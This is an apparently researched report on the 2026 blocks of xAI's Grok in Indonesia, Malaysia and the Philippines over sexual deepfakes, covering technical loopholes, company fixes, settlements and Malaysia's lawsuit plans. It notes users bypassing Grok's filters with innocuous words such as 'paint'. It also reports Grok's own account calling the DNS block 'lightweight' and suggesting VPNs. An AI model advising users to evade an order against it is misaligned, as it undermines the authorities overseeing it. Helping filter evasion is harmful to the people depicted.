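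Kompas suggested that the gaps arose because the block was only a few days old and some people were using VPNs. VPNs can't explain the Guardian's result. Some providers may have been slow to act, or may have blocked the app's domain names but not the website's. Neither newspaper's results show whether the website was still available when the block ended on 1 February.

Ashri also reported that many X users in Indonesia complained after the announcement that direct messages were failing, and that some had trouble posting comments. The cause is unknown. A provider may have accidentally caused these faults by blocking a name that Grok and X share, or X may have had an unrelated problem.

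Malaysian providers appear to have done more. On 12 January, the day after the MCMC's announcement, *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026), from the Malaysian news site TRP, reported that they had blocked Grok's website and app. Grok still worked on X, both in the X app and in a browser. The article partly attributed this to a VPN because Grok's answers gave that explanation. A chatbot's answers are poor evidence about its user's connection, and nobody needed a VPN to use Grok on X because the restriction did not cover X.

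Days into the Malaysian block, Grok's account posted on X, "Still here! That DNS block in Malaysia is pretty lightweight". Campaign Asia took the remark from the Guardian. The post was machine-written and is not proof of what the providers did, although they usually used DNS blocking. Nusca reported that the account had also apologised for the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and suggested that a VPN might help. A company account was therefore advising people how to get around an order against the company's own product, whether or not anyone at xAI intended it.

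In the Philippines, the NTC sent its order to all internet providers, according to GMA News' *DICT*. The best technical clue from any of the three countries comes from customers of Globe, one of those providers. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reports that people who opened grok.com on Globe's network on the afternoon of 16 January saw a warning that their connection was not private. A browser expects a website to present a certificate, which is digital proof that the server belongs to the name the user typed. The certificate these users received came from a Globe server with "forbiddenaccess" in its name.

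The browser had therefore reached Globe instead of Grok. DNS redirection would produce this error, though a provider could also cause it by intercepting the connection. BitPinas, a cryptocurrency news site, recognised the message from earlier NTC blocks on unregistered crypto exchanges.

Medilo (2026), in *The Philippines Just Banned Grok AI Chatbot Due to Deepfake Concerns*, found on the same day that the Grok app had stopped responding but that Grok still worked in the X app. BitPinas also reported that Grok was available on X, but said that people using the chatbot features in X's phone app saw a "Connection Issue" notice. Both reports may be right, because tagging Grok in a public post and opening a chat with it inside X are separate features, and the chat may have relied on a domain name that some providers had blocked.

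Renato Paraiso, the head of the Philippines' CICC, said on the day of the block that people could still use Grok on X. He called this "the challenge for us" because the government could only block websites (Venzon, 2026, *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok*).

| Access route | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's website | Open in the Kompas and Guardian tests; unknown later | Blocked in TRP's test | Blocked on Globe; no test found for other providers |
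| Grok's phone app | Failed in the Guardian's test | Blocked in TRP's test | Failed in Medilo's test |
| Grok on X | Open | Open | Open, though some chatbot features in the X app failed |
| New downloads from app stores | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Standalone Grok through a VPN | Open, according to users | Open, according to users | Open, according to users |
| Any version, for users abroad | Not covered by the block | Not covered by the block | Not covered by the block |

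### The missing measurements

Each of these tests covers a few connections at one moment. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a project that measures internet censorship, collects much broader evidence. Volunteers run its app, which tries to open a list of websites from their own connections and records where each attempt fails. OONI has more than 22 million measurements from 534 networks in Indonesia alone.

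OONI does not appear to have published a measurement of Grok's website for any of the three blocks. Sinar Project recorded the Malaysian block in Yusof's *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok* (2026), but as a news item without test results. Figures for 10 January to 1 February may well exist from Cloudflare Radar, which tracks internet traffic by country, or from services that track demand for VPNs, but none have been found.

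OONI's data could have shown which networks blocked the website, on which days and by what method. That would have mattered a lot in Malaysia, where earlier blocks were patchy. When the country blocked the dating app Grindr in April 2024, OONI recognised the block because providers answered lookups with an address it already associated with censorship. But *Malaysia blocked Grindr* (Xynou, 2024) reports the block on only some of the 13 networks that volunteers had tested, and the results varied over time.

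The block on MalaysiaNow, a news site, was even patchier. *Malaysia blocked MalaysiaNow and website of former MP* (Xynou, 2023) reports that OONI confirmed it on only 4 of 25 networks, and that only one of the four, Digi, showed signs of it throughout. If providers handled Grok in the same way, many Malaysians could have opened its website on an ordinary connection. Providers may have been more thorough with Grok because the MCMC had announced the block publicly.

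Traffic figures would have shown how many people stopped using standalone Grok, and VPN figures would have given a rough idea of how many tried to get around the block. After the Philippines reversed a later block on the chat service Discord, for instance, use of Proton VPN there stayed high, according to TechRadar's *Proton VPN usage in the Philippines remains high*. The Grok block might not have produced a visible change. Aguda described Grok's use in the Philippines as "really just small" compared with rivals such as ChatGPT, Medilo reported.

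Neither kind of data would show how many people kept using Grok on X, because their connections would look like any other use of X.

### Grok inside X

When someone tags Grok in a post, X's servers pass the request to Grok, and the finished picture comes back as an ordinary post. The user's phone doesn't need to look up grok.com, so blocking that domain name does not stop these requests.

The stronger network methods would have failed too. Address blocking can't separate Grok on X from the rest of X when both use the same addresses. Because the traffic is encrypted, a provider that inspects it can see that a customer has connected to X, but not whether that customer is reading the news or asking for a picture of a classmate in a bikini. Only the company could turn Grok off for one country and leave the rest of X running.

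The governments' remaining option was to block X itself, as Komdigi had threatened to do on 7 January. Indonesia had 25.2 million X accounts in early 2025, the third most of any country, according to figures Ashri cited from the research site Datareportal. A block on X would have made it much harder for those users to request or see Grok's pictures. It would also have cut them off from everything else on the network, including victims who needed to look for pictures of themselves there and report them.

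The three governments left X open, so their blocks covered only the less visible part of the problem. The blocks still had some value because the most explicit images came from the website, and where a block worked, people needed a VPN or another workaround to make more of them. On X, the company itself limited users in Indonesia and Malaysia by restricting image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 9 January, the day before the first block.

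### Users abroad

Even a complete block on X would have covered only connections through the blocking country's own internet providers. The request to alter a picture of the Malaysian lawyer Azira Aziz apparently came from the Philippines, so no Malaysian provider would have carried it. The Philippine block would not have stopped the request either, because the user made it through X. The same thing could have happened to her again with all three blocks in force.

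If Malaysia had blocked X, fewer people around a Malaysian victim would have seen such a picture on X, but people abroad could still have shared it there and sent copies through other services.

A national block is therefore most useful when the person making the picture and the person in it live in the same country, as in the Johor case of the teenager who sold sexual images of classmates. Nobody has published figures on how often this was true of Grok images. The available counts don't link users' locations to victims' locations, so it is impossible to estimate how many images even a perfect block would have prevented.

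Geoblocking, in which a company switches off a feature for users who appear to be in certain countries, has the same weakness. If xAI blocked only users in Indonesia from using Grok to undress people in photos, someone elsewhere could still use it on a photo of a woman in Jakarta. To protect her, xAI would have to stop Grok from making such pictures for all users.

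## What X and xAI changed, and how access was restored

Unlike the internet providers, xAI could stop Grok from making these pictures for users everywhere. It began restricting Grok before the first block took effect and added further restrictions in several steps until March. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the companies' fullest account of these steps. Its dates don't always match what X announced at the time.

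### The changes in order

X Corp and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they started investigating on 28 December, the day Grok's account apologised for the picture of two girls. They searched X for pictures that broke their rules and suspended some of the users responsible. Around 4 January, xAI tightened the filters against sexual images of children, according to a letter from the companies' lawyers quoted in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). These included input filters, which check a user's request and can reject it before Grok makes a picture.

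Users noticed the next change overnight between 8 and 9 January. When non-subscribers asked for a picture in a public reply on X, Grok's account told them that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. xAI said this would let it hold people accountable if they abused the account, according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

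The paywall covered only one way of using Grok. Gold reported for CNN in *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that anyone could still edit a picture with the "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's website and app still made images for free. Someone could therefore still undress a classmate in a photo for free and post the result on X by hand.

The "edit image" button sent users to grok.com, where Grok did the editing, according to the Canadian report. Malaysian providers blocked that site two days after the paywall appeared, so the button presumably stopped working for many people in Malaysia without a VPN. If so, the block somewhat limited what people could do from within X, even though Grok's public replies still worked.

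xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had made another change on 8 January, which X did not announce at the time. It stopped Grok's account from responding to requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people, including attempts to get around the filters. Users had been getting past the earlier filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

On 14 January X announced two restrictions, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Grok's account would no longer let any user, including subscribers, edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also geoblock the generation of pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such pictures were illegal. The geoblock covered both Grok's public account and the separate Grok chat inside X.

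X's statement set no geographical limit on the ban on edits through Grok's account. The geoblock applied only in certain countries, which X did not list. The Associated Press combined the two restrictions when it reported that edits would stop only where they were illegal. TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok editing images real people* (2026) names Britain as one of the geoblocked countries. X does not appear to have said whether the geoblock covered Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, although all three governments considered such pictures illegal.

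X's statement also did not mention standalone Grok. xAI told the Canadian regulator that on 14 January it had extended its 8 January measures to the website, the app and the chat inside X. In the Dutch case, the companies' lawyers wrote that worldwide limits on pictures of real people in revealing clothing had been in place "as of at least 20 January", which is consistent with the earlier date. They listed only the website and the two versions of Grok on X, and the judge found it unclear why they had left out the app.

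Apple privately threatened in January to remove Grok from its App Store, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), which quotes a letter from Apple to US senators obtained by NBC News. Apple reviewed new versions of the X and Grok apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and approved a later one after xAI had made more changes.

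Around 19 March, free users lost access to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reports that paying users also complained of much lower limits and that xAI had given no official explanation. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) attributes the change to rising demand and reports that an xAI employee confirmed on X that Imagine would be for subscribers only "in the near term".

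xAI gave the Canadian regulator a different impression. It listed the closure of the Imagine tab to free users among its new safeguards against sexual deepfakes. The change may have served both purposes, since it saved computing power and made anonymous abuse harder. It did not end free images altogether, because xAI said that it had only limited what free users could make in the chat tab of standalone Grok.

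### What each government accepted

None of the three governments appears to have published the companies' promises in full. What is known comes mostly from officials' descriptions.

| | Philippines | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access restored | 21 January | 23 January | 1 February |
| Company officials named | xAI | X | X Corp |
| Promise, as officials described it | No more image manipulation and no pornography; two days later, tighter limits on prompts about real people | Safety measures already in place; compliance with Malaysian law | Technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules, incident response |
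| Form | Pledge to officials, with a meeting on the terms still to come | Confirmation at a meeting | Letter to the minister |
| Check before access returned | CICC said it had checked the safeguards | MCMC accepted X's "initial confirmation" | Komdigi evaluated the letter; no published test |
| What would trigger a new block | Not stated | Not stated, though the MCMC promised firm action on violations | Any inconsistency or further violation |

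#### The Philippines

By 19 January, three days into the Philippine block, the DICT had acknowledged "corrective actions" by xAI without giving details, according to *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (Technobaboy, 2026). On 21 January the CICC said it would restore access. In a statement quoted in *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (Lema, 2026), the CICC said the company had told it that Grok "will no longer use any content manipulation".

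An end to all content manipulation would go much further than anything X had announced. X had restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but a complete end to manipulation would also stop someone from changing the background of a holiday photo. Manila Bulletin reported a somewhat narrower pledge, to disable manipulation features that could be used for deepfakes and to exclude all pornography. Mitra (2026), in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms*, reported that the pledge covered the "local version" of Grok. Neither X nor xAI appears to have announced a separate Philippine version.

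Other official statements make the broad pledge hard to believe. Daily Tribune's *DICT eyes lifting Grok ban with protections* (2026), which covers a DICT briefing held the same day, says that high-risk features were now limited to premium accounts. If so, xAI had put them behind a paywall, not removed them. The DICT's formal statement of 23 January was also narrower. It mentioned tighter restrictions on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's rules, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). The CICC probably overstated what xAI had offered, though xAI may have promised more in private than it announced.

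It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone checked the safeguards. Paraiso said officials had checked them and were satisfied. But the DICT relied on "information provided by xAI" to conclude that the company had dealt with the immediate misuse, and it described some of xAI's commitments as "self-policing". According to Newsbytes.PH, several agencies carried out a technical assessment before the block was lifted, but Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* places the assessment before the block began. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026) dates the DICT's investigation from 16 to 21 January, which fits the Newsbytes.PH version. Even on that timeline, the agencies had only five days, and the CICC announced Grok's return before the meeting meant to settle the terms.

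Aguda also said that once xAI had protected the Philippines, the DICT would unblock Grok "and you can use us as reference in other countries", according to When In Manila's *From Ban to Back Online*. Indonesia and Malaysia were still blocking Grok at the time, so a recommendation from a third government in the region could have helped the company.

#### Malaysia

X's representatives met the MCMC and the communications ministry on 21 January. The MCMC lifted its block two days later, saying that X had confirmed the required measures were in place, Bernama reported. The MCMC said it would keep monitoring Grok and deal firmly with any violation.

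Press accounts differ on whether X had already introduced the measures. Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026) reports that X had committed to introducing them, while The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) quotes the MCMC as saying X had already implemented them. Wong (2026), in *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, first wrote that the MCMC acted after confirming the measures, but later wrote that X confirmed them. None of these reports lists the measures.

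The MCMC got closer to what it had asked for, because X now said it had preventive measures, whereas before the block X Corp had mostly pointed to its reporting tools. But the MCMC mentioned only X's confirmation, although it had sent notices to both X Corp and xAI, and xAI operated the website and app that Malaysian providers had blocked. Free Malaysia Today's headline adds to the confusion, since Grok on X had stayed available throughout.

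#### Indonesia

Indonesia waited longest to restore access and is the only one of the three countries known to have received a written commitment. Komdigi was still waiting for proof of compliance on 26 January, according to Bernama. Alexander Sabar, Komdigi's head of digital supervision, announced Grok's conditional return on 31 January (Carmona, 2026, *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*).

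X Corp's letter to Meutya described stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to certain features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Komdigi promised to keep verifying and testing these measures, and Alexander said it would block Grok again if it found inconsistencies or violations. The reports of his announcement do not explain how Komdigi would test Grok or how many failures it would tolerate.

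The four measures closely resemble what the companies later described to the Canadian regulator. By the end of January, the companies had added filters, put some image features behind a paywall, revised X's internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January, and used a crisis protocol that dated from December. ANTARA quotes Alexander as calling the letter's contents "concrete plans", but according to *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026), a report by the Indonesian state radio RRI, X Corp had already implemented the measures. If RRI is right, the letter mainly listed changes the companies had already made worldwide. The only part specific to Indonesia that Komdigi described was a promise to cooperate and meet X Corp's duties as a registered operator there.

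### Whether the blocks caused the changes

The earliest changes came before the blocks, so the blocks cannot have caused them. The order of events also makes it hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to the later changes.

| Date | Pressure on the companies | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December to 4 January | Public complaints; the MCMC's first notice on 3 January | Searches for abusive posts; tighter filters on images of children |
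| 7 to 9 January | Indonesia's threat to block Grok and X; the MCMC's second notice | Paywall on Grok's public replies; filter on sexualised edits, by xAI's account |
| 10 to 14 January | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; British inquiry on 12 January; Californian inquiry on 14 January | Edit ban and geoblock announced; filter extended to standalone Grok, by xAI's account |
| 16 to 21 January | Philippine block; the other two blocks still in force | Worldwide limits in place by 20 January, by the lawyers' account |
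| March | Dutch court hearing on 12 March | Grok Imagine limited to subscribers |

The timing of X's announcement on 14 January is the strongest evidence that the blocks influenced the company, but timing alone can't show whether the blocks or two inquiries announced around the same time mattered. Indonesia had blocked Grok four days before X's announcement, and Malaysia three days before. Britain's media regulator announced an inquiry on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, a few hours before X's statement.

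xAI told the Canadian regulator that on 8 January, two days before any country blocked Grok, it had stopped Grok's account from making sexualised edits. If that date is right, part of the announcement described a change xAI had already made. The company had a reason to give an early date, because the regulator was examining whether it had acted fast enough. AI Forensics' figures offer some support for xAI's account. The share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from more than half in late December to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January, so something had changed before or around the time of the announcement. The paywall could also explain part of that fall.

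X's announcement also gives little sign that it was responding to Indonesia and Malaysia in particular. X could have satisfied those two governments by changing Grok only for users there, but it announced an edit ban for everyone. The geoblock was more clearly a response to national governments, but the country known to be covered was Britain, where X said it was complying with a law against making non-consensual deepfakes. TechSpot reported that British ministers, who had not blocked Grok, claimed "vindication".

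India also got assurances without blocking Grok. Government sources cited in LexisNexis' *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026) said that by 11 January X had accepted its mistake, promised to follow Indian law and blocked around 3,500 pieces of content. India's IT ministry had warned X and rejected its first response as inadequate, much as the MCMC did.

Apple's threat is the best-documented cause of any single change. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and accepted its second, so xAI had to change the app to keep it in the store. The account comes from Apple itself, writing to senators who wanted to know what it had done. Still, it connects a demand to a particular change, and no comparable evidence exists for the three blocks. Apple could also have stopped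 new downloads on iPhones, which was a bigger commercial threat than incomplete blocks in three countries.

The blocks are more likely to have prompted the limits on Grok if those limits began on 20 January, when all three blocks were in force and X and xAI were about to settle with Malaysia and the Philippines. The companies may have tightened Grok that day to have something to show the two governments. But their lawyers said only that the limits were in place by 20 January, and xAI gave Canada an earlier date, 14 January. The March paywall came more than six weeks after the last block ended, so the blocks are unlikely to have directly caused it.

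The blocks probably did more to make the companies deal with these three governments. Malaysia had received two unsatisfactory replies before its block. Ten days into the block, X's representatives met the MCMC and confirmed preventive measures. xAI contacted the DICT after Aguda had announced the Philippine block, and X Corp wrote to Meutya while Grok was blocked in Indonesia. Other pressures may also have helped, since the MCMC had threatened legal action before its meeting with X.

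### The threat of a block and the value of national promises

Nuurrianti Jalli, who researches media and technology in Southeast Asia, argues that the threat of a block presses companies to respond quickly. Events in early January fit this argument better than the idea that the blocks themselves changed Grok. On 7 January, Komdigi threatened to block both Grok and X. Within two days, Grok's public account had a paywall and, according to xAI, a new filter. Komdigi then blocked only Grok, which put much less of the companies' business at risk, and X Corp took about three weeks to satisfy the ministry.

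The sequence suggests that pressure from these countries led to the changes, but doesn't prove it, since Britain, France and India were also pressing X that week. Grok was a small service in some of these countries, as Aguda said of the Philippines, so losing access there would have done xAI little harm. A threat to block X itself is more serious, but the companies may have doubted that Indonesia would cut off millions of ordinary users.

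*Grok and the limits of national law in a borderless digital world*, a commentary in The Jakarta Post (2026), argues that blocking a service may calm public anger but does little about the lack of coherent accountability behind the problem. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, warns that blocks by individual countries could drive users to get around them or move harmful content to less regulated services. Companies could also follow different rules in each country, leaving people less protected where the rules are weakest.

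Trajano still saw value in the three blocks because the governments had set conditions for ending them and had not waited for a comprehensive AI law. In the commentary, Trajano recommends common standards across ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, including risk assessments and safety requirements for image tools before release. These standards would not depend on each government threatening a company after people had been harmed.

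Jalli's argument is about speed, but a company can respond quickly without solving the problem. The Philippines reached a settlement in five days, but its officials gave conflicting accounts of what xAI had promised. A government that restores access in return for a general assurance may also find its next threat less effective, because the company has learned that such an assurance is enough.

Promises to individual governments have some use. Komdigi can hold X Corp to the commitments in its letter, and it has said publicly that it may block Grok again. This gives the ministry a simpler case than it had in January, when it first had to decide what safeguards Grok lacked. The Philippine and Malaysian governments are in a weaker position because neither has published a clear list of what the companies agreed to do.

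To the extent that they worked, the worldwide limits on Grok protected the people in the pictures better than a promise covering one country, because users abroad can alter their photos too. The companies appear to have introduced at least some of these limits before the Philippines acted.

The three governments would also have had trouble using the companies' own figures to check compliance. When the Canadian regulator asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes, X Corp could report only that it had removed 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one for standalone Grok. Komdigi, the MCMC and the CICC would therefore have needed to test the website and app themselves, and the accounts of their settlements include no test results.

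Canada and the Netherlands later obtained more precise terms without having internet providers block Grok. The companies agreed to give the Canadian regulator an annual independent audit and quarterly reports with figures on their safeguards. The Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop making images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, and to confirm in writing how it had complied. It set a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day xAI failed to comply, up to 10 million euros. But the Dutch order came on 26 March and the Canadian report on 11 June, while all three Southeast Asian governments had their assurances by 1 February.

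## Malaysia's legal action against X and xAI

On 13 January, two days into the block, Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, announced that it had appointed solicitors and would start proceedings against X Corp and xAI "shortly". There appears to be no public record that it filed a claim.

### The announcement

Fahmi first raised the possibility of legal action in a speech in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. He said the MCMC was "considering suing or taking X to court" and recalled that it had already sued Telegram, Malay Mail (2026) reported. In a statement later that day, the MCMC named both X and xAI and treated the decision to sue as made, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026).

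The MCMC accused the companies of failing to keep users in Malaysia safe and of taking "no remedial action" after its notices of 3 and 8 January. That was an overstatement if it referred to Grok as a whole, since xAI had put Grok's public replies behind a paywall by 9 January. But the MCMC now described the notices as orders to remove offending content, so it may have meant that the pictures were still online. Reports of the statement do not mention a sum of money or the legal ground for the claim.

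### Who is responsible for the picture

The MCMC argued that X Corp and xAI could be liable even though users had asked for the images, because the companies controlled how Grok was designed, released and moderated. "Liability cannot be disclaimed where systemic safeguards have failed", it said. On this theory, if a user types "put her in a bikini" and Grok complies, the companies are responsible along with the user because they built and released the tool. The MCMC added that the companies may have facilitated unlawful activity by not enforcing their own rules.

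The companies would probably argue that the user is the author of the image, because the user chose the photo, wrote the request and meant to humiliate someone, while Grok only carried out the instruction. X Corp had already taken a similar position when it answered the MCMC by pointing to its tools for reporting posts. Section 233 would help this defence because the offence requires intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass. That intent is much easier to prove against someone who uses Grok to undress a classmate in a photo than against the company whose software processed the request.

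This defence suits a website that hosts pictures better than it suits Grok. A host stores what other people have made and often learns about a picture only when somebody reports it. Grok makes the picture on computers that xAI controls, so xAI can refuse the request before the picture exists. On X, Grok's own account then publishes the result.

xAI could compare Grok to ordinary photo-editing software, whose makers rarely get the blame when someone uses it to fake a nude. But a company that sells a program for people to run at home doesn't handle each edit, and xAI does. Grok had also refused some of these requests in May 2025, which makes it hard to argue that refusing was impossible.

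The defence is stronger when a user has tricked Grok, and a court might reasonably hold xAI less responsible for the resulting pictures. Siti Salina Saidin, an AI researcher at Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, warned that experienced users could get past the new restrictions by manipulating prompts or combining several tools, according to The Sun's *Govt reviews X licensing after Grok misuse* (2026). But in early January, AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough to produce such pictures.

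Plaintiffs in the United States and Britain have made arguments similar to the MCMC's. A class action filed in California on 23 January, the day Malaysia lifted its block, alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and failed to build in safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing xAI. Her case relies partly on a law that has made it a crime since February 2026 to create an intimate image without consent. A court applying that law to Grok would have to decide who "created" the image. xAI had not filed a defence by July, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

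The Amsterdam court's March order, which required xAI itself to stop making the images, is the closest to an answer so far. It suggests that the user's role in making them does not excuse the company, but the order was interim and does not bind a Malaysian judge.

### What became of the case

The MCMC contacted X at 10 a.m. the next morning, 14 January, to set up a meeting, according to The Star's *MCMC and X to meet over Grok concerns next week, says Fahmi* (2026). The lawsuit then gradually dropped out of the news. Free Malaysia Today's *Grok can no longer generate explicit content, says Fahmi* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports that the MCMC had been "earlier considering" legal action. The Sun's report on Fahmi's answer in Parliament on 22 January describes the regulator as still considering it, nine days after the MCMC said it had appointed solicitors.

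At a press conference on 23 January, Fahmi said that X had sent documents about its new measures and that the MCMC had found that several of the measures worked. He praised the company for attending meetings and showing commitment to Malaysian law. When reporters asked what would happen if the violations recurred, he said that the authorities could restrict Grok again under the Communications and Multimedia Act. Neither The Star's *X has submitted proof of remedial action over Grok misuse, says Fahmi* (2026) nor Malay Mail (2026) mentions the lawsuit in its report of the press conference.

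Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced commencement of legal action* says that the MCMC "initiated" legal action on 13 January, but also that formal proceedings were still to come. As of June 2026, the entry's timeline ended with the lifting of the block. No filing, settlement or formal withdrawal has been reported since.

The MCMC's lawsuits against Telegram and Google were both public, so an unpublicised suit against X would be odd, though possible. The regulator most likely let the matter drop once X cooperated, but no official appears to have confirmed this.

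### The Online Safety Act and platform licences

On 13 January Fahmi said that the companies' conduct broke the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Online Safety Act 2025, according to The Sun. Ten days later he acknowledged that the Online Safety Act did not yet apply to X.

The Online Safety Act came into force on 1 January 2026, ten days before the block. The platforms it covers must reduce the risk of users seeing harmful content, protect children, give users a way to get help, make the most serious material inaccessible and prepare an online safety plan. A company that neglects these duties risks a penalty of up to 10 million ringgit, according to *Online safety in Malaysia*, a guide by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Some response deadlines are as short as one hour, and penalties may extend to individual officers, according to Mayer Brown's *Short deadlines, significant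 penalties* (2026).

The MCMC can also give a platform written directions under the Act. Disobeying a direction is a crime punishable by a fine of up to one million ringgit, plus up to 100,000 ringgit for each day the offence continues after conviction. Fahmi gave these figures to Parliament in June, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil edition (2026).

The Star's *Online Safety Act comes into force to protect users* (2026) explains that all these duties fall on companies licensed under the Communications and Multimedia Act. Since 1 January 2026, Malaysia has automatically treated any messaging or social media service with at least eight million users in the country as licensed. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC’s announcement*, the rule is meant to cover large platforms that had not applied for a licence, whether or not they have an office in Malaysia. The Star's *Major social media,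 messaging platforms now deemed licensed in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Fahmi listed Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok among the platforms covered.

X was exempt because it said it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users. It first told the MCMC this in January 2025, when Fahmi replied that the regulator needed time to verify the figure, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MY govt to verify X's claims following social media license snub*. A year later, Fahmi was still relying on the company's own figure, according to Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026). The MCMC does not appear to have published the result of any check.

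The exemption seriously weakened the planned lawsuit, because the MCMC could not easily accuse X of breaking licence conditions or Online Safety Act duties that did not apply to it. The MCMC could still have alleged negligence or relied on the older content rules in the Communications and Multimedia Act, but it would then have had to address who made the picture.

Two days after announcing the lawsuit, the government was considering changing the social media user threshold, according to Bernama's *Communications Ministry Mulls Revising Social Media User Threshold Following AI Grok Issues* (2026). A lower threshold would cover X, but probably not standalone Grok, which is neither a messaging service nor a social network. In November the government was also drafting a bill on the use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action*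 (2026).

### Suing a company based abroad

X Corp and xAI are American companies, and a regulator that sues a foreign company usually needs a court's permission to deliver the claim abroad. The company can then dispute the court's power to hear the case. An X subsidiary faced such a challenge in Singapore, whose legal system, like Malaysia's, has English roots. It sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in July 2024 and delivered the papers in Washington in August. In October, before any argument about the substance of the claim, Media Matters challenged the Singapore court's jurisdiction, according to Singapore Law Watch's *X subsidiary sues US media watchdog in Singapore*.

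If a defendant doesn't respond, the court can give judgment by default. The MCMC won such a judgment in November 2025 against the two Telegram channels it had sued along with Telegram, and the court ordered the channels to shut down, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC presses ahead with legal action against X over user safety*. A default judgment against xAI might have been just as easy to win, but the MCMC would still have had to enforce it.

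A Malaysian court can seize property in Malaysia, but neither X Corp nor xAI is known to have much there. To collect in the United States, the MCMC would need an American court to recognise the judgment. American courts often enforce ordinary money judgments from abroad, but they generally won't collect another government's fines or penalties. Punitive damages awarded to a regulator could look very much like a penalty.

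Australia had already had difficulty taking legal action against X. Its online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, went to court to make X remove footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church. She dropped the case in June 2024, after several hearings and the expiry of a temporary order to hide the video, according to JURIST's *Australia drops legal battle against X over church stabbing footage* (2024).

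The block avoided all these problems because the MCMC directed it at Malaysian internet providers. It also took effect on the day of the announcement, while a contested lawsuit could have taken years.

### The lawsuits against Google

The MCMC later showed that it was willing to sue a large American company when it announced two lawsuits against Google on 25 November 2026 over content on YouTube. It asked for a total of 600 million ringgit, or about 145 million US dollars. Each claim is for 300 million ringgit, split equally between general damages, aggravated damages and exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC sues Google for RM600m over ‘systemic failure’ to curb harmful content* (2026).

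The first lawsuit accuses Google of negligence and of breaching its legal duties and licence conditions by mishandling thousands of items linked to gambling, scams and fraud. The MCMC sent YouTube 74,703 reports between 1 January and 28 October, nearly all about online gambling, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's internet regulator sues Google LLC over harmful content* (2026). Xinhua reports that YouTube responded or removed the material within a day in 32,781 of the gambling cases, or about 44%, and never responded in 4,950.

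Malaysiakini reports 2,781 cases and an end date of 8 October. Both are Xinhua's figures with one digit missing, so Xinhua's are probably right. If 2,781 were correct, YouTube would have acted within a day on fewer than 4% of the reports.

The second lawsuit is about videos of the blogger Wan Azri Wan Deris, known as Papagomo, that people had republished on YouTube. The Kuala Lumpur High Court had issued a temporary injunction against the content on 19 June. According to Malaysiakini, the material in the lawsuits includes statements against government leaders. This has little to do with protecting women from sexual deepfakes, and is the kind of use that free-speech groups had worried about when they criticised the MCMC's powers.

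| | X Corp and xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 January 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Stage reached | Solicitors appointed; no known filing | Two lawsuits filed |
| Licence | X exempt, on its own user figures | YouTube automatically licensed |
| Complaints or reports | 17 complaints about Grok | 74,703 reports to YouTube |
| Damages sought | None announced | 600 million ringgit |

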